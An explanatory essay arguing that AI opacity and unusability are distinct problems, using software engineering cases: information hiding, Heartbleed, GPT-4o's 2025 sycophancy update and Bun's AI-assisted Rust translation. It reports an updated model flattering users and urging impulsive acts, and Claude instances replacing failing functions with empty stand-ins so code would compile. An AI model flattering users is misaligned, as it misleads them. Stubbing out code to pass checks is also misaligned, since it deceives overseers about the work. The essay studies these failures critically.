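# Whether Opacity and Unusability Are Distinct Problems for AI Systems

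## What opacity and unusability mean

An artificial intelligence system is opaque to a person who does not understand how its internals produce its outputs. Most advanced systems are opaque to nearly everyone, including the engineers who build them, because they run on neural networks. These are large mathematical functions that get their behaviour from training on data, rather than from rules written by a programmer as in ordinary software. A system is unusable for a purpose if nobody can responsibly rely on it for that purpose. In public discussion, people often treat opacity as proof of unusability, reasoning that nobody can rely on a system that nobody understands.

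Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* gives a popular version of the argument, in which trust depends on being able to anticipate what someone will do. The largest networks contain trillions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can look through them to find out why a self-driving car swerved, or failed to swerve, when a child ran into the road. A human driver could at least explain the choice. The essay concludes that AI "fails the predictive requirement for trust".

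That conclusion depends on the premise that a person who cannot explain a system's behaviour cannot predict it either. But people predict a great deal that they cannot explain. A commuter who has taken the same bus for ten years knows that it runs late on Fridays but may not know why. KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance* records a similar point from the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who replied that nobody knows how an AI builds its model, but he does not know how he catches a ball either. *Why humans can't trust humans* (2023) makes the point through parody, repeating the essay's opening with "humans" in place of "AI" so that other people become the alien minds with impenetrable inner workings.

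The essay answers the parody by arguing that humans can predict one another because they share human experience, and that they share none with a machine. This reply has some merit, but it changes the argument. Shared experience is a source of evidence about how other people will behave, so the question becomes whether tests and records of use can provide equally good evidence about a machine.

### Numbers that anyone can read

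A neural network chains together many simple arithmetic operations. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training a language model starts with random parameters. The network tries to predict the next word of a text, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers are about as involved in this process as a gardener is in the growth of a tomato plant.

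Anyone with a trained model's file can read every parameter and record the activations, the values its internal components produce as it processes a prompt. A neuroscientist with the equivalent for a human brain would have a complete wiring map and an electrode on every neuron. Yet someone with all these numbers would still lack an explanation of the model's behavior and would struggle to predict its answer to a new prompt without running it.

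Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used an analogy with ordinary software to argue online against the claim that neural networks are "white boxes" that researchers can analyse with essentially no effort. He imagined giving a software engineer a one-terabyte compiled program. (Compiling translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and removes much of what made the code readable to people.) The engineer can look at every bit, step through the program as it runs and use tools that try to reconstruct readable code. Byrnes predicted that most engineers would still call the program closer to a black box than to a white one.

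Byrnes's opponent, who did interpretability research at the non-profit group EleutherAI, answered that a network has an advantage over the compiled program because developers can retrain it to do many things. Byrnes replied that being able to change a thing is hardly related to understanding how it works. A black box may have plenty of knobs that change what it does without showing how it works. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but anyone can understand its mechanism after thirty seconds of explanation.

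The field's terms reflect the distinction between access and understanding. Black-box testing judges a system only by its inputs and outputs, for example by sending a language model thousands of prompts and grading the replies. White-box methods read or alter the internals. A researcher might record some of the model's activations on one prompt, insert them while it processes another, and see whether the answer changes. Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by what happens inside it, and relies heavily on white-box methods.

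Interpretability research has had some success, for instance in locating where a model stores certain facts, but it has also produced puzzling results. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one part, yet could change the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part. In other cases, they switched off one component and found that the remaining components took over its function. White-box methods therefore give access to a model's internals but do not guarantee that researchers will understand them.

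### Opaque to whom

Philosophers usually start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind, whose computations run too fast and involve too many steps for any person or group to follow. He also noted an older dispute, which his definition leaves open, about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real.

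*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes a later definition from Durán and Formanek, under which a process is opaque to a person who lacks access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of the justification. Durán still allows that opaque results can be justified. He defends computational reliabilism, the view that evidence of an algorithm's reliability can justify trust in its results without transparency. But the later definition makes it easier to confuse opacity with unusability, because a hasty reader could take it to mean that every opaque result is unjustified, which would rule out reliance by definition.

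A system is always opaque to someone in particular, so the source of the opacity matters. Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 paper that much of the later literature discusses, distinguished opacity due to secrecy, lack of training, and scale. In the first case, a company or a state may keep a system's workings secret. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. It is closed to outsiders because it is proprietary, though its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow. In the second case, the workings are open to inspection, but the person inspecting them lacks the technical education to understand them. In the third, the system is so large that even experts cannot understand it. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* objects that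 Burrell never defines opacity itself, and treats her category of scale as a variant of Humphreys's idea. Her distinction is still useful in practice because disclosure removes secrecy and teaching remedies a lack of training, but neither helps much when a model has a trillion parameters.

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who doesn't understand a system's decision. Opacity is shallow when, for example, a bank tells an applicant only that "the system has decided", although its own staff could find out why. It is standard when the experts don't understand the decision either, and deep when no expert could, even with the best efforts. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) add that a system people could understand in principle may stay opaque in practice because developers retrain some models within weeks or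 months, and a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, draws another distinction. We may fail to understand how a network learns, meaning how training alters its parameters, or what it has learned, meaning which features of the data it now uses. His main example comes from particle physics. In a 2014 benchmark, Baldi and colleagues compared deep networks with simpler methods on simulated collisions. The simpler methods did much better when the researchers supplied quantities that physicists calculate from the detector readings, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. The deep networks did well on the basic readings alone and improved only modestly with the extra quantities. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the networks were learning the information in those quantities on their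 own. A physicist could know the training algorithm completely and still be unable to say which features of the data a network had learned to use.

### What usability requires

A system is usable for a stated purpose if it is reliable enough for that purpose, evidence is available that it is, and its users can meet the duties that come with the purpose. Reliability is how often the system does what is required under stated conditions, whether or not anyone knows the rate. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on psychological research by Malle and Ullman to distinguish capability, which is being able to do the task, from reliability, which means the system can be expected to do it at all times and under a variety of conditions.

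Justified reliance on a system requires good evidence that it is reliable enough for the job. This requirement is separate from reliability itself, because a system can be reliable without anyone having such evidence. Suppose two people own identical copies of an image classifier. One copy has a long test record, while the other is untested and its owner doesn't know where it came from. Both copies make the same mistakes at the same rate, but only the first owner has the evidence needed to justify relying on the classifier.

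A small sample reveals little about a classifier's error rate. If errors are independent, a classifier that errs once in a hundred cases will classify ten test cases correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and one that errs once in twenty will do so about 60 per cent of the time. Ten correct answers are therefore weak evidence for distinguishing the two, whereas a thousand cases would show roughly ten errors against fifty. This calculation does not depend on how either classifier works internally.

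Test results are a reliable guide only if the test cases resemble the cases that come later. Caltech's *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* asks for evidence that a technology works "in all kinds of conditions", which is more than most purposes need and more than any test can show. When good test results mislead, the usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained and tested on and those it receives in use. University of Melbourne's *Would you trust an AI Operative in the field?* mentions self-driving vehicles that could not navigate correctly when there was snow on the road. An excellent record on dry roads would have been accurate, but it would not have helped predict this failure.

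A correct output is sometimes not enough, because the people using a system may also have duties to meet. Wood imagines a weapon that finds and hits enemy vehicles every time but takes no account of civilians nearby. Although it is highly reliable at hitting its targets, a commander with a legal duty to weigh civilian deaths against military gain cannot leave the strike to it. Other uses carry a duty to give reasons. Müller observes that a person who asks why a bank refused them a credit card wants a justification as well as a causal explanation, and the bank has to be able to provide that justification.

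All three requirements apply to the whole arrangement in which people use a system, which may be better than the system alone. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroid trails in the Hubble Space Telescope's image archive. Volunteers had marked 1,488 trails in part of the archive, and astronomers used their work to train a classifier whose workings were opaque to them. When run on the full archive, the classifier found 2,487 possible new trails. The scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701, leaving nearly a third unconfirmed, which would be a poor rate for a system working alone. Having experts check each find made the search usable without anyone needing to understand how the classifier worked.

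### Four combinations and two claims

Any system may be opaque or understood, and either kind may be usable or not. Everyday life offers an example of each.

| | Usable | Not usable |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | A simple thermostat, for heating a room. A metal strip bends as it warms and breaks the circuit, and the room has stayed warm all winter. | A sundial, for catching a night train. Its owner knows exactly how it works, and after dark it shows nothing. |
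| **Opaque** | A trained guide dog, for walking to the shops. Its owner cannot say how it picks a path, but knows its training and has walked with it for years. | An unlabelled pill from the back of a drawer, for a headache. The finder knows neither how it works nor what it does. |

The pill may be a perfectly good painkiller, but the finder lacks the evidence needed to use it. Finding the original packet would supply that evidence and make the pill usable, even though the finder would have learned no pharmacology. The guide dog counts as usable because of its training and record, rather than because its owner trusts it. Wood argues that trust often comes from familiarity, and notes that owners may trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Such trust can be misplaced, as it is when a trusted dog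 bites someone.

The claim that opacity and unusability are distinct problems can be about concepts or causes. The conceptual claim is that the words name different conditions. The table establishes this, because each condition occurs without the other. The causal claim is that opacity does not make systems unusable in practice, and no set of examples like these could establish that. Smoking and lung cancer are also different things, and some smokers never get lung cancer, but smoking still causes it.

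Opacity could make a system unusable by interfering with any of the requirements for use. It may keep reliability low, because engineers have trouble correcting a system when they cannot see why it errs. Doboszewski and Elder grant that this would have applied to the asteroid classifier if it had been prone to errors. Opacity may also weaken the evidence. Wood and Rebera point out that users of an opaque system may not know which mistakes it could make, or why, and so cannot limit it to conditions where those mistakes would be harmless. Where there is a duty to give reasons, opacity may make that duty impossible to fulfill.

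How much harm an opaque system's errors cause depends on the setting in which it is used. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque program that flags possible threats for a security service and wrongly flags an unarmed person. A guard checks the footage, sees no weapon, and dismisses the alert. The same program inside a weapon that selects and fires on targets by itself could kill someone. The program is equally opaque in both settings, but only in the first can a person catch the error before it causes harm.

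Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early defence of keeping the two problems apart in 2019. She had asked colleagues informally why they avoided methods such as deep learning, and a substantial majority told her that they did not know how to interpret the results. Holm thought the objection important. An engineer and an AI system may both learn to predict whether a bridge will collapse, she wrote, but only the engineer can explain the prediction in terms that others can evaluate. She nevertheless accepted a black box under any one of three conditions:

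- A wrong answer costs little compared with the value of a right one. Her examples were targeted advertising and the sorting of pixels in images of materials, where a few doubtful pixels matter less than the hours a graduate student would otherwise spend.
- The black box produces the best results available, as she believed of systems that help radiologists to detect cancers.
- It gives people new ideas to investigate. A network trained on images of the retina proved able to identify a patient's gender, a difference that nobody had noticed in retinas before, and researchers set out to find the reason.

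None of these conditions requires anyone to understand the system, but those about cost and best results require knowing how it performs, since nobody can call its results the best without measuring them. Holm acknowledged that both conditions assume a user who can work out the costs and define the best result, and warned that bias, brittleness and inputs from outside the training domain could upset either calculation. A system that only suggests ideas needs less evidence of its performance, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time people spend checking it.

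The opposing view is that opacity removes the grounds for relying on a system. Doboszewski and Elder quote Watson, who asked in 2022 how anyone can be sure a model is right with "no idea why it predicts the values it does". *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) traces both poor understanding and badly judged trust to the treatment of AI systems as black boxes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues for interpretability research because of a related worry.

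## Software components used through their interfaces

Most programmers build on code they have never read. To sort a list, for example, a programmer calls a sorting routine that somebody else wrote. The programmer deals only with the routine's interface (the ways other code can call it and get results back) and leaves the implementation (the code that does the sorting) to its author. Since the early 1970s, engineers have had an argument for hiding implementations on purpose.

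### Two ways to divide an index program

The argument comes from David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how a team should divide a program into modules, meaning pieces of work assigned to different programmers. His example was a program that makes an index from lines of text, such as book titles. The program takes each line and repeatedly moves the first word to the end, so that "Pride and Prejudice" also yields "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and". It prints all these lines in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title under any of its words. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as if it were a large project.

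He thought most programmers would divide the work by steps. One module reads the lines into memory, others work out the shifts, sort them and print them, and a master module runs these modules in turn. The modules pass their results as tables in memory, so all the programmers must agree on the exact layout of those tables, including how many characters fit in each unit of memory.

Parnas preferred to divide the program by the design decisions that might later change. In his version, a line-storage module holds the text, and other modules can reach it only by calling functions. For example, CHAR(r,w,c) returns character c of word w in line r. Only the programmer who writes the line-storage module needs to know where that character sits in memory. The module for shifted lines offers similar functions, and nobody who calls them can tell whether it stores every shift in advance or computes each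 one on request.

He then went through five decisions that were likely to change and asked which modules somebody would have to rewrite.

| What changes | Modules affected if the team divides by steps | Modules affected if the team divides by design decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the incoming text | Input | Input |
| Whether memory holds all the lines at once | Every module | Line storage |
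| How many characters go into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Whether the program stores the shifted lines or only an index to them | Shifting, alphabetizing, output | Shifting |
| Whether the program sorts everything at once or bit by bit | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizing |

Packing four characters into each unit of memory saves space, but with a small amount of text it may be faster to store one character per unit. Switching to that layout means changing every module if the team divided the program by steps, because every module contains code that assumes the packed layout. If the team followed Parnas, one programmer rewrites CHAR so that it still returns the same letters, and the other programmers don't need to know about the change.

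Parnas thought that an interface should reveal as little as possible about how a module works, a principle he called information hiding. He criticised his own design for revealing too much, which he classed as a design error. It fixed the order in which the shifted lines appeared, although no other module needed that order, and this ruled out a version that produced the lines already alphabetized.

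Hiding slows a program down, since calling a function for every character is slower than reading a table. Parnas suggested tools that would merge the modules' code when assembling the program, which could remove the boundaries between modules from the final product. He pointed out that programs built under the two divisions might be identical once assembled. He still counted them as different systems, because the runnable form of a program "need only be used for running", while people use other forms to change, document and understand it.

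A neural network lacks most of those other forms. Its weights are the runnable form, and nobody wrote a readable version that a tool then converted into the weights. The training code and data can't replace that version because, as Boge's distinction implies, they record how the network learned, not what it learned. Interpretability researchers are trying to write the readable version afterwards. In Parnas's program, by contrast, a module is opaque only to the programmers of the other modules, and its author can explain it.

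### What the user relies on instead

Someone who uses a component without seeing inside it can usually rely instead on a specification, a stable version, tests, and somebody who can repair it.

A specification states what a component must do. The report version of Parnas's index paper (1971) contains a complete specification for the line-storage module, listing each function's inputs, possible return values and effects. It also covers misuse, such as a program asking for a character from a line that does not exist. The module then calls an error routine, which the module's user has to write and which should contain instructions for recovering. The user therefore finds out about the mistake at once, whereas a module without this check might return a wrong letter.

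Tests show whether the component meets its specification and whether it suits the user's purpose. A stable version keeps those results relevant, because a test of last year's release is evidence about this year's only to the extent that the two behave alike. Having someone to repair the component matters because some faults are discovered only after people have started to rely on it. *Software Engineering at Google* calls it "a significant gamble" to run a project that cannot take in a security fix. Stability and repair conflict, because a user who never changes versions also keeps the faults.

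The user can have all four without knowing anything about the implementation. But somebody has to know enough to repair the component, which becomes important when it is a language model.

### Behaviour outside the specification

Users sometimes rely on behaviour that a specification doesn't cover. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever its makers have promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law.

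Google's book illustrates Hyrum's Law with a hash table, a structure that stores items so that a program can find them quickly. In the example, a hash table holding apple, banana, carrot, durian and eggplant returned durian first and banana last. The makers of a hash table usually promise nothing about this order, but programmers write code that depends on it anyway, despite the prominent warnings that *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* mentions. Their code breaks when a new release changes the order. Some programming languages now shuffle the items to discourage this habit. According to the book, some programmers have used the shuffling as a source of random numbers, and their code would break if it stopped.

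Experts also write code that depends on behavior an interface doesn't guarantee. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) discusses this problem in LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. If a compiler's code depends on the order of items in a hash table, or on how a sorting routine arranges equal items, the compiler's output can vary from one build to the next.

Whether such reliance is a mistake depends on the program's purpose. Google's engineers see no harm in a short-lived program that depends on the order of a hash table, provided that nothing underneath it changes, but they would call the same assumption incorrect in a program that has to last ten years. Knowing more about the internals would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because a programmer who has read the code and knows which order to expect has more reason to rely on it. The programmer needs to know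 which behaviours the makers remain free to change.

Sometimes users have to deal with a component's internals even when they would rather ignore them. Joel Spolsky, a programmer, described this problem in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), published on Joel on Software. By an abstraction he meant a simplified view of something more complicated, and his main example was TCP, a basic method of sending data over the internet. TCP runs on top of another method, IP, which may lose, damage or reorder the data. TCP makes up for this by checking what arrives, requesting replacements for missing pieces and putting the pieces in order, regardless of why a piece went missing. It can provide a dependable service on top of an undependable one because deliveries are easy to check, but it cannot get data through a severed network cable.

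Spolsky concluded that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. Another of his examples was SQL, a language in which people state what they want from a database and the software determines how to find it. Some databases answer much faster if the query specifies that a=b, b=c and a=c than if it leaves out the last condition, even though that condition follows from the others and the answer is the same. A person who finds the query too slow therefore has to learn how the database carried out the search. Spolsky's summary was that abstractions save people time working but not time learning.

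Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that Spolsky's law of leaky abstractions is too dogmatic. Software for handling very large whole numbers gives the same results however the processor does its multiplication, and without abstractions nobody could maintain a large program. The objection is fair, and several of Spolsky's own examples of leaks concern speed or breakdowns, which specifications often don't cover. A programmer may use a database for years without knowing how it plans a search, and then suddenly need to know. They don't have to understand it themselves if they can reach someone who does.

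### A flaw that anyone could have read

Code that anyone can read can still be unsafe to rely on, which suggests that hidden internals are not the main obstacle to reliance. OpenSSL, an encryption library that websites use to protect their connections, has public source code. In April 2014 its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in that code for more than two years.

The flaw was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and a number giving its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL used that number without checking it against the message's actual length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive those bytes followed by whatever came next in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the private keys that protected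 the site's traffic.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that the flaw initially affected between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular on the web. The repair was a few lines of code that made OpenSSL discard any message shorter than its stated length. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL and none took the time to review the code after its release. Digital Trends counted 11 people on the project, most of them volunteers and only one working full-time. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, thought the mystery was why such failures had not happened more often.

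Automated checks missed the flaw too. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, found that most of the popular tools that scan source code for weaknesses would not have caught it, because OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for them. Ordinary test suites would probably have missed it, since developers mostly test what a program does with correct input. Measuring which lines of code the tests had run could not have helped, because the flaw was a missing line.

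Two groups eventually found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other. Neel Mehta, of Google's security team, was reviewing the source code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, were using a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program malformed input to see how it reacts. Fuzzing can work entirely from outside the program, as could the scan that Durumeric and colleagues used to find vulnerable servers. They sent heartbeat messages that broke the published standard and recorded which servers answered, since a sound server should have rejected the messages. A bug in their scanner recorded servers as safe when they took too long to reply, which the researchers estimated gave a false negative rate of 6.5 to 10.5 per cent.

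Heartbleed shows that the readability of code is no evidence that it is reliable until somebody competent has read it. Readability was still useful, because Mehta found the flaw by reading the code, and Google repaired its own servers the same day. Other users still had to install the repair. The 500 most popular sites had all done so within 48 hours of the public announcement, but almost two months later 3 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million remained vulnerable.

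### Where the understanding sits

*Nobody knows how the whole system works* (Surfing Complexity, February 2026), by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, collects views on building with technology that one does not understand. The technology strategist Simon Wardley thought it dangerous to build things without understanding their underlying mechanisms. Adam Jacob, a software entrepreneur, argued that AI had become too useful for programmers to give up, even though it moves them further from those mechanisms. Bruce Perens, a founder of the open-source movement, replied in effect that what Wardley feared had already happened, because many developers have mistaken ideas about how modern processors and operating systems work.

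The fourth view came from a 1994 book by Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT. He had heard a sociologist complain that fewer than 20 per cent of Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered whether the sociologist, or anyone else, knew, because a full answer would include the routing of long-distance calls, echo suppression, satellites, repair crews and corporate finance.

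Hochstein thought that all four were right. Wardley replied in the comments that it had never been a problem that one individual didn't understand everything. An executive who never looks at code relies on a chain of people who do, from senior developers who review their juniors' work to outside suppliers. The understanding exists somewhere in that chain, or people can at least recover it. Wardley argued that the executive delegates attention, but people who use code from a language model delegate comprehension as well, because the chain then contains only a system that produces plausible explanations of what it has already written.

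Another comment describes an ordinary system that people did understand, though much of that understanding seems to have depended on one engineer. Peter Ludemann recalled working in 1977 on an early digital telephone exchange. The team tried and failed to fit a century of telephone engineering into a few neat layers. They borrowed a veteran engineer called George, and programmers went to his office all day to ask what one piece of equipment would do when another sent it a certain signal. George would think for a bit or consult a shelf of binders.

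Heartbleed is a harder case for Wardley. For two years any competent programmer could have worked out what the heartbeat code did. The understanding was recoverable in his sense, but it protected nobody because nobody recovered it. Once people knew about the flaw, they could identify the missing check and add it. A chain of understanding therefore helps most with repair, and it provides evidence of reliability only when people in the chain do the reading or testing.

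By that standard, code written by a language model is only partly new. It is still ordinary code, and engineers can study it as they study old programs whose authors have left. Wardley accepts that companies recover an understanding of such programs, though often with difficulty. The new problem is that there may never have been anyone who understood the code and could explain it. There may also be far more code than anyone has time to read.

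One proposal is to stop reading code and rely on executable specifications, which a computer can run as tests. In *Wardley Was Right*, Zietsman recalls telling Wardley that nobody would need to read the code if the specification proved itself automatically, but he has since changed his mind. The developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, relied heavily on tests when they accepted an AI's translation of their program. Tests can provide strong evidence, but they check only what somebody thought to include. The published standard for heartbeats already required software to reject the malformed messages that later exposed vulnerable servers.

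Wardley's description fits much better when the component is itself a language model. The company that trained the model has engineers who understand the training method, the computers and the software that delivers the answers. But it has no expert or documentation to consult about how the weights produce those answers.

### A hosted language model as a component

Many people use a language model that runs on its provider's computers. They send text and receive text back, but have no copy of the model. How many of the usual supports do they have?

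AI models may have a specification of sorts. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and it explicitly discourages sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. But unlike Parnas's specification, which determines exactly which letter CHAR should return, general principles don't determine exactly what a model should reply to a person who is thinking of leaving their job. Two very different replies might both be acceptable.

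Stability is weaker still. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since introducing it a year earlier. It released this one over 24 and 25 April 2025. The interface and the model's name stayed the same, but the model became noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

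A change in how OpenAI trained the model may have been part of the cause. In one stage of training, developers score a model's replies and adjust its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer to hear agreement. It also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

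Information hiding is meant to prevent this kind of accident. In Parnas's index program, a programmer can change how the program stores text in memory and be fairly sure that the alphabetizing will still work, because the two parts connect only through a few well-defined functions. The changes to GPT-4o all went into a single set of weights with no such boundary between them, so testing each change alone could not reveal their combined effect.

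OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results, and later called that the wrong decision. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, a gap similar to the one in OpenSSL's tests. OpenAI could have measured it without knowing anything about the model's internals, by giving the model bad ideas and counting how often it praised them. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

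OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In one respect this was easier than repairing Heartbleed, because nobody has to understand a fault to go back to a version without it. But going back works only if an earlier version was good enough, and it discards whatever the update had improved. ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week at the time according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, could not restore the earlier version themselves and had to wait for the company to do it.

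Users had also come to depend on the model in ways OpenAI had not planned for, much as Hyrum's law would predict. The company acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Someone deciding whether to confront their family relies partly on the model's tone, and tests of its mathematical ability will not show that the tone has changed.

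*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives a formal account of why old evidence stops being good enough. In its example, an AI agent helping Oma renew her passport checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but the agent is no longer justified in relying on it because it has no evidence about the new one. Test results for a hosted model become outdated in the same way when the provider changes the model. Oma knows she edited the form, but if the provider doesn't announce an update, users can mistake outdated results for current ones.

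Some providers reduce this problem by offering developers dated versions that stay fixed for a while. Developers can also run the same test questions every day to detect unannounced changes. Even a fixed model may answer the same question differently at different times. Alglave and Cousot allow for this by requiring checks on each proposed action.

Such checks are easy for some tasks, and for those tasks a changeable and opaque model can be as useful as the unreliable network underneath TCP. If a company uses a model to copy figures from invoices into a spreadsheet, a few lines of ordinary code can check that the items add up to the printed total and send any invoice that fails to a clerk. If an update makes the model worse at reading invoices, the clerk will probably notice first. A person who asks the same model whether to leave their job has no comparable way to check the answer.

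## A program translated by AI and accepted on its tests

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. Developers use it to run servers and to install and test other code, and they download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 one engineer, supervising many copies of an AI model, translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days, and nobody claims to have read all of it.

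The engineer was Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, and most of what is known about the translation comes from him. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. He is therefore describing the success of a tool his employer sells.

Sumner wanted to leave Zig because Bun kept leaking memory and sometimes crashed. A Zig program must release each piece of memory it allocates exactly once. Memory that is never released gradually fills up the machine, and releasing memory too early or twice may crash the program or corrupt data. Rust releases memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, unless the programmer marks that code "unsafe". Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to translate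 Bun by hand, with no time for other repairs, and said the team would never have done it.

### How Sumner divided the work

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation, in which each Zig file became a Rust file with the same structure and behaviour, and left improvements for later. He spent about three hours with Claude deciding which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern, and saved their decisions as a guide. Claude also worked out how long each piece of memory had to last. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to the rest.

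The translation was done through about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with up to 64 instances of the model running at once. In a typical workflow, one instance wrote code, two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning, because Sumner thought that whoever writes code, human or AI, is biased towards getting it accepted. One reviewer found a bug in code that had compiled and looked plausible. The code used a library to schedule the closing of a connection but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

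In early runs, instances interfered with each other's files, and when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner generally changed the instructions and reran the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the instances worked through them as a list.

### What decided whether the translation was right

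Testing requires a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. It may be a test suite, which records the expected results in advance, or an older program that people already trust. New programs often have neither, but both can be available for a translation. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version the same way it had tested the Zig version. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Reviewers could also compare the Rust code with the old Zig code.

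When the full suite first ran on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor the team tested. Sumner made sure the tests had run, tried some commands himself and merged the translation into Bun's main code. By his count, nobody had skipped or deleted a test.

A test suite can also record limits of the old program that nobody needs to keep. One test gave Bun a file with tables nested 25,000 deep and expected an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test. Nobody could tell from the test alone that this was an improvement.

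### What people read

At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the final change added just over a million lines. Sumner read the translation guides, watched the workflows for problems, checked whether the reviewing instances were catching differences between the two versions, and read "a lot of the code" next to the original Zig. His confidence therefore rested mainly on the tests and on a review process he had sampled.

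The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so if Claude misunderstood some feature of Rust, every reviewer might share the mistake. The compiler and the test suite provided more independent evidence.

Sumner was confident enough to merge the translation in May but not to release it. He published no fixed list of conditions for release. By July the team had completed 11 rounds of security review with another Claude tool and addressed the findings. It had also run about 100 billion fuzz tests on the parts of Bun that read files and code, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

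Some people were already relying on the Rust version. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Anthropic moved it to the Rust version on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, which supports Sumner's claim that the Rust version was in wide use. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's programs, had found that the Zig version leaked memory and that database connections did not recover after a pause. It tested the Rust version for the same failures and launched a public service on it before the stable release. These tests gave Prisma good evidence for its own purpose, because they covered problems that had already affected it.

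### What went wrong afterwards

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that worked before the translation but not after it), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

In one case, the Zig code used an "assert", a check that a condition holds, and the check also added a file to a list that Bun needed. Claude translated it into a Rust check that runs in developers' builds but not in release builds. Developers' builds still added the file, so testing them could not have revealed the error. Release builds did not add it, and some web pages failed to update when a programmer edited them.

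Another regression involved the space Bun reserves for long file names. Claude had replaced the Zig version's value of 2,048 with a temporary 64 and noted in a comment that a later phase should change it. This cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Every test had passed, so evidently none had reached the new limit. A person reading the file might have noticed the comment and caught the problem that the tests missed.

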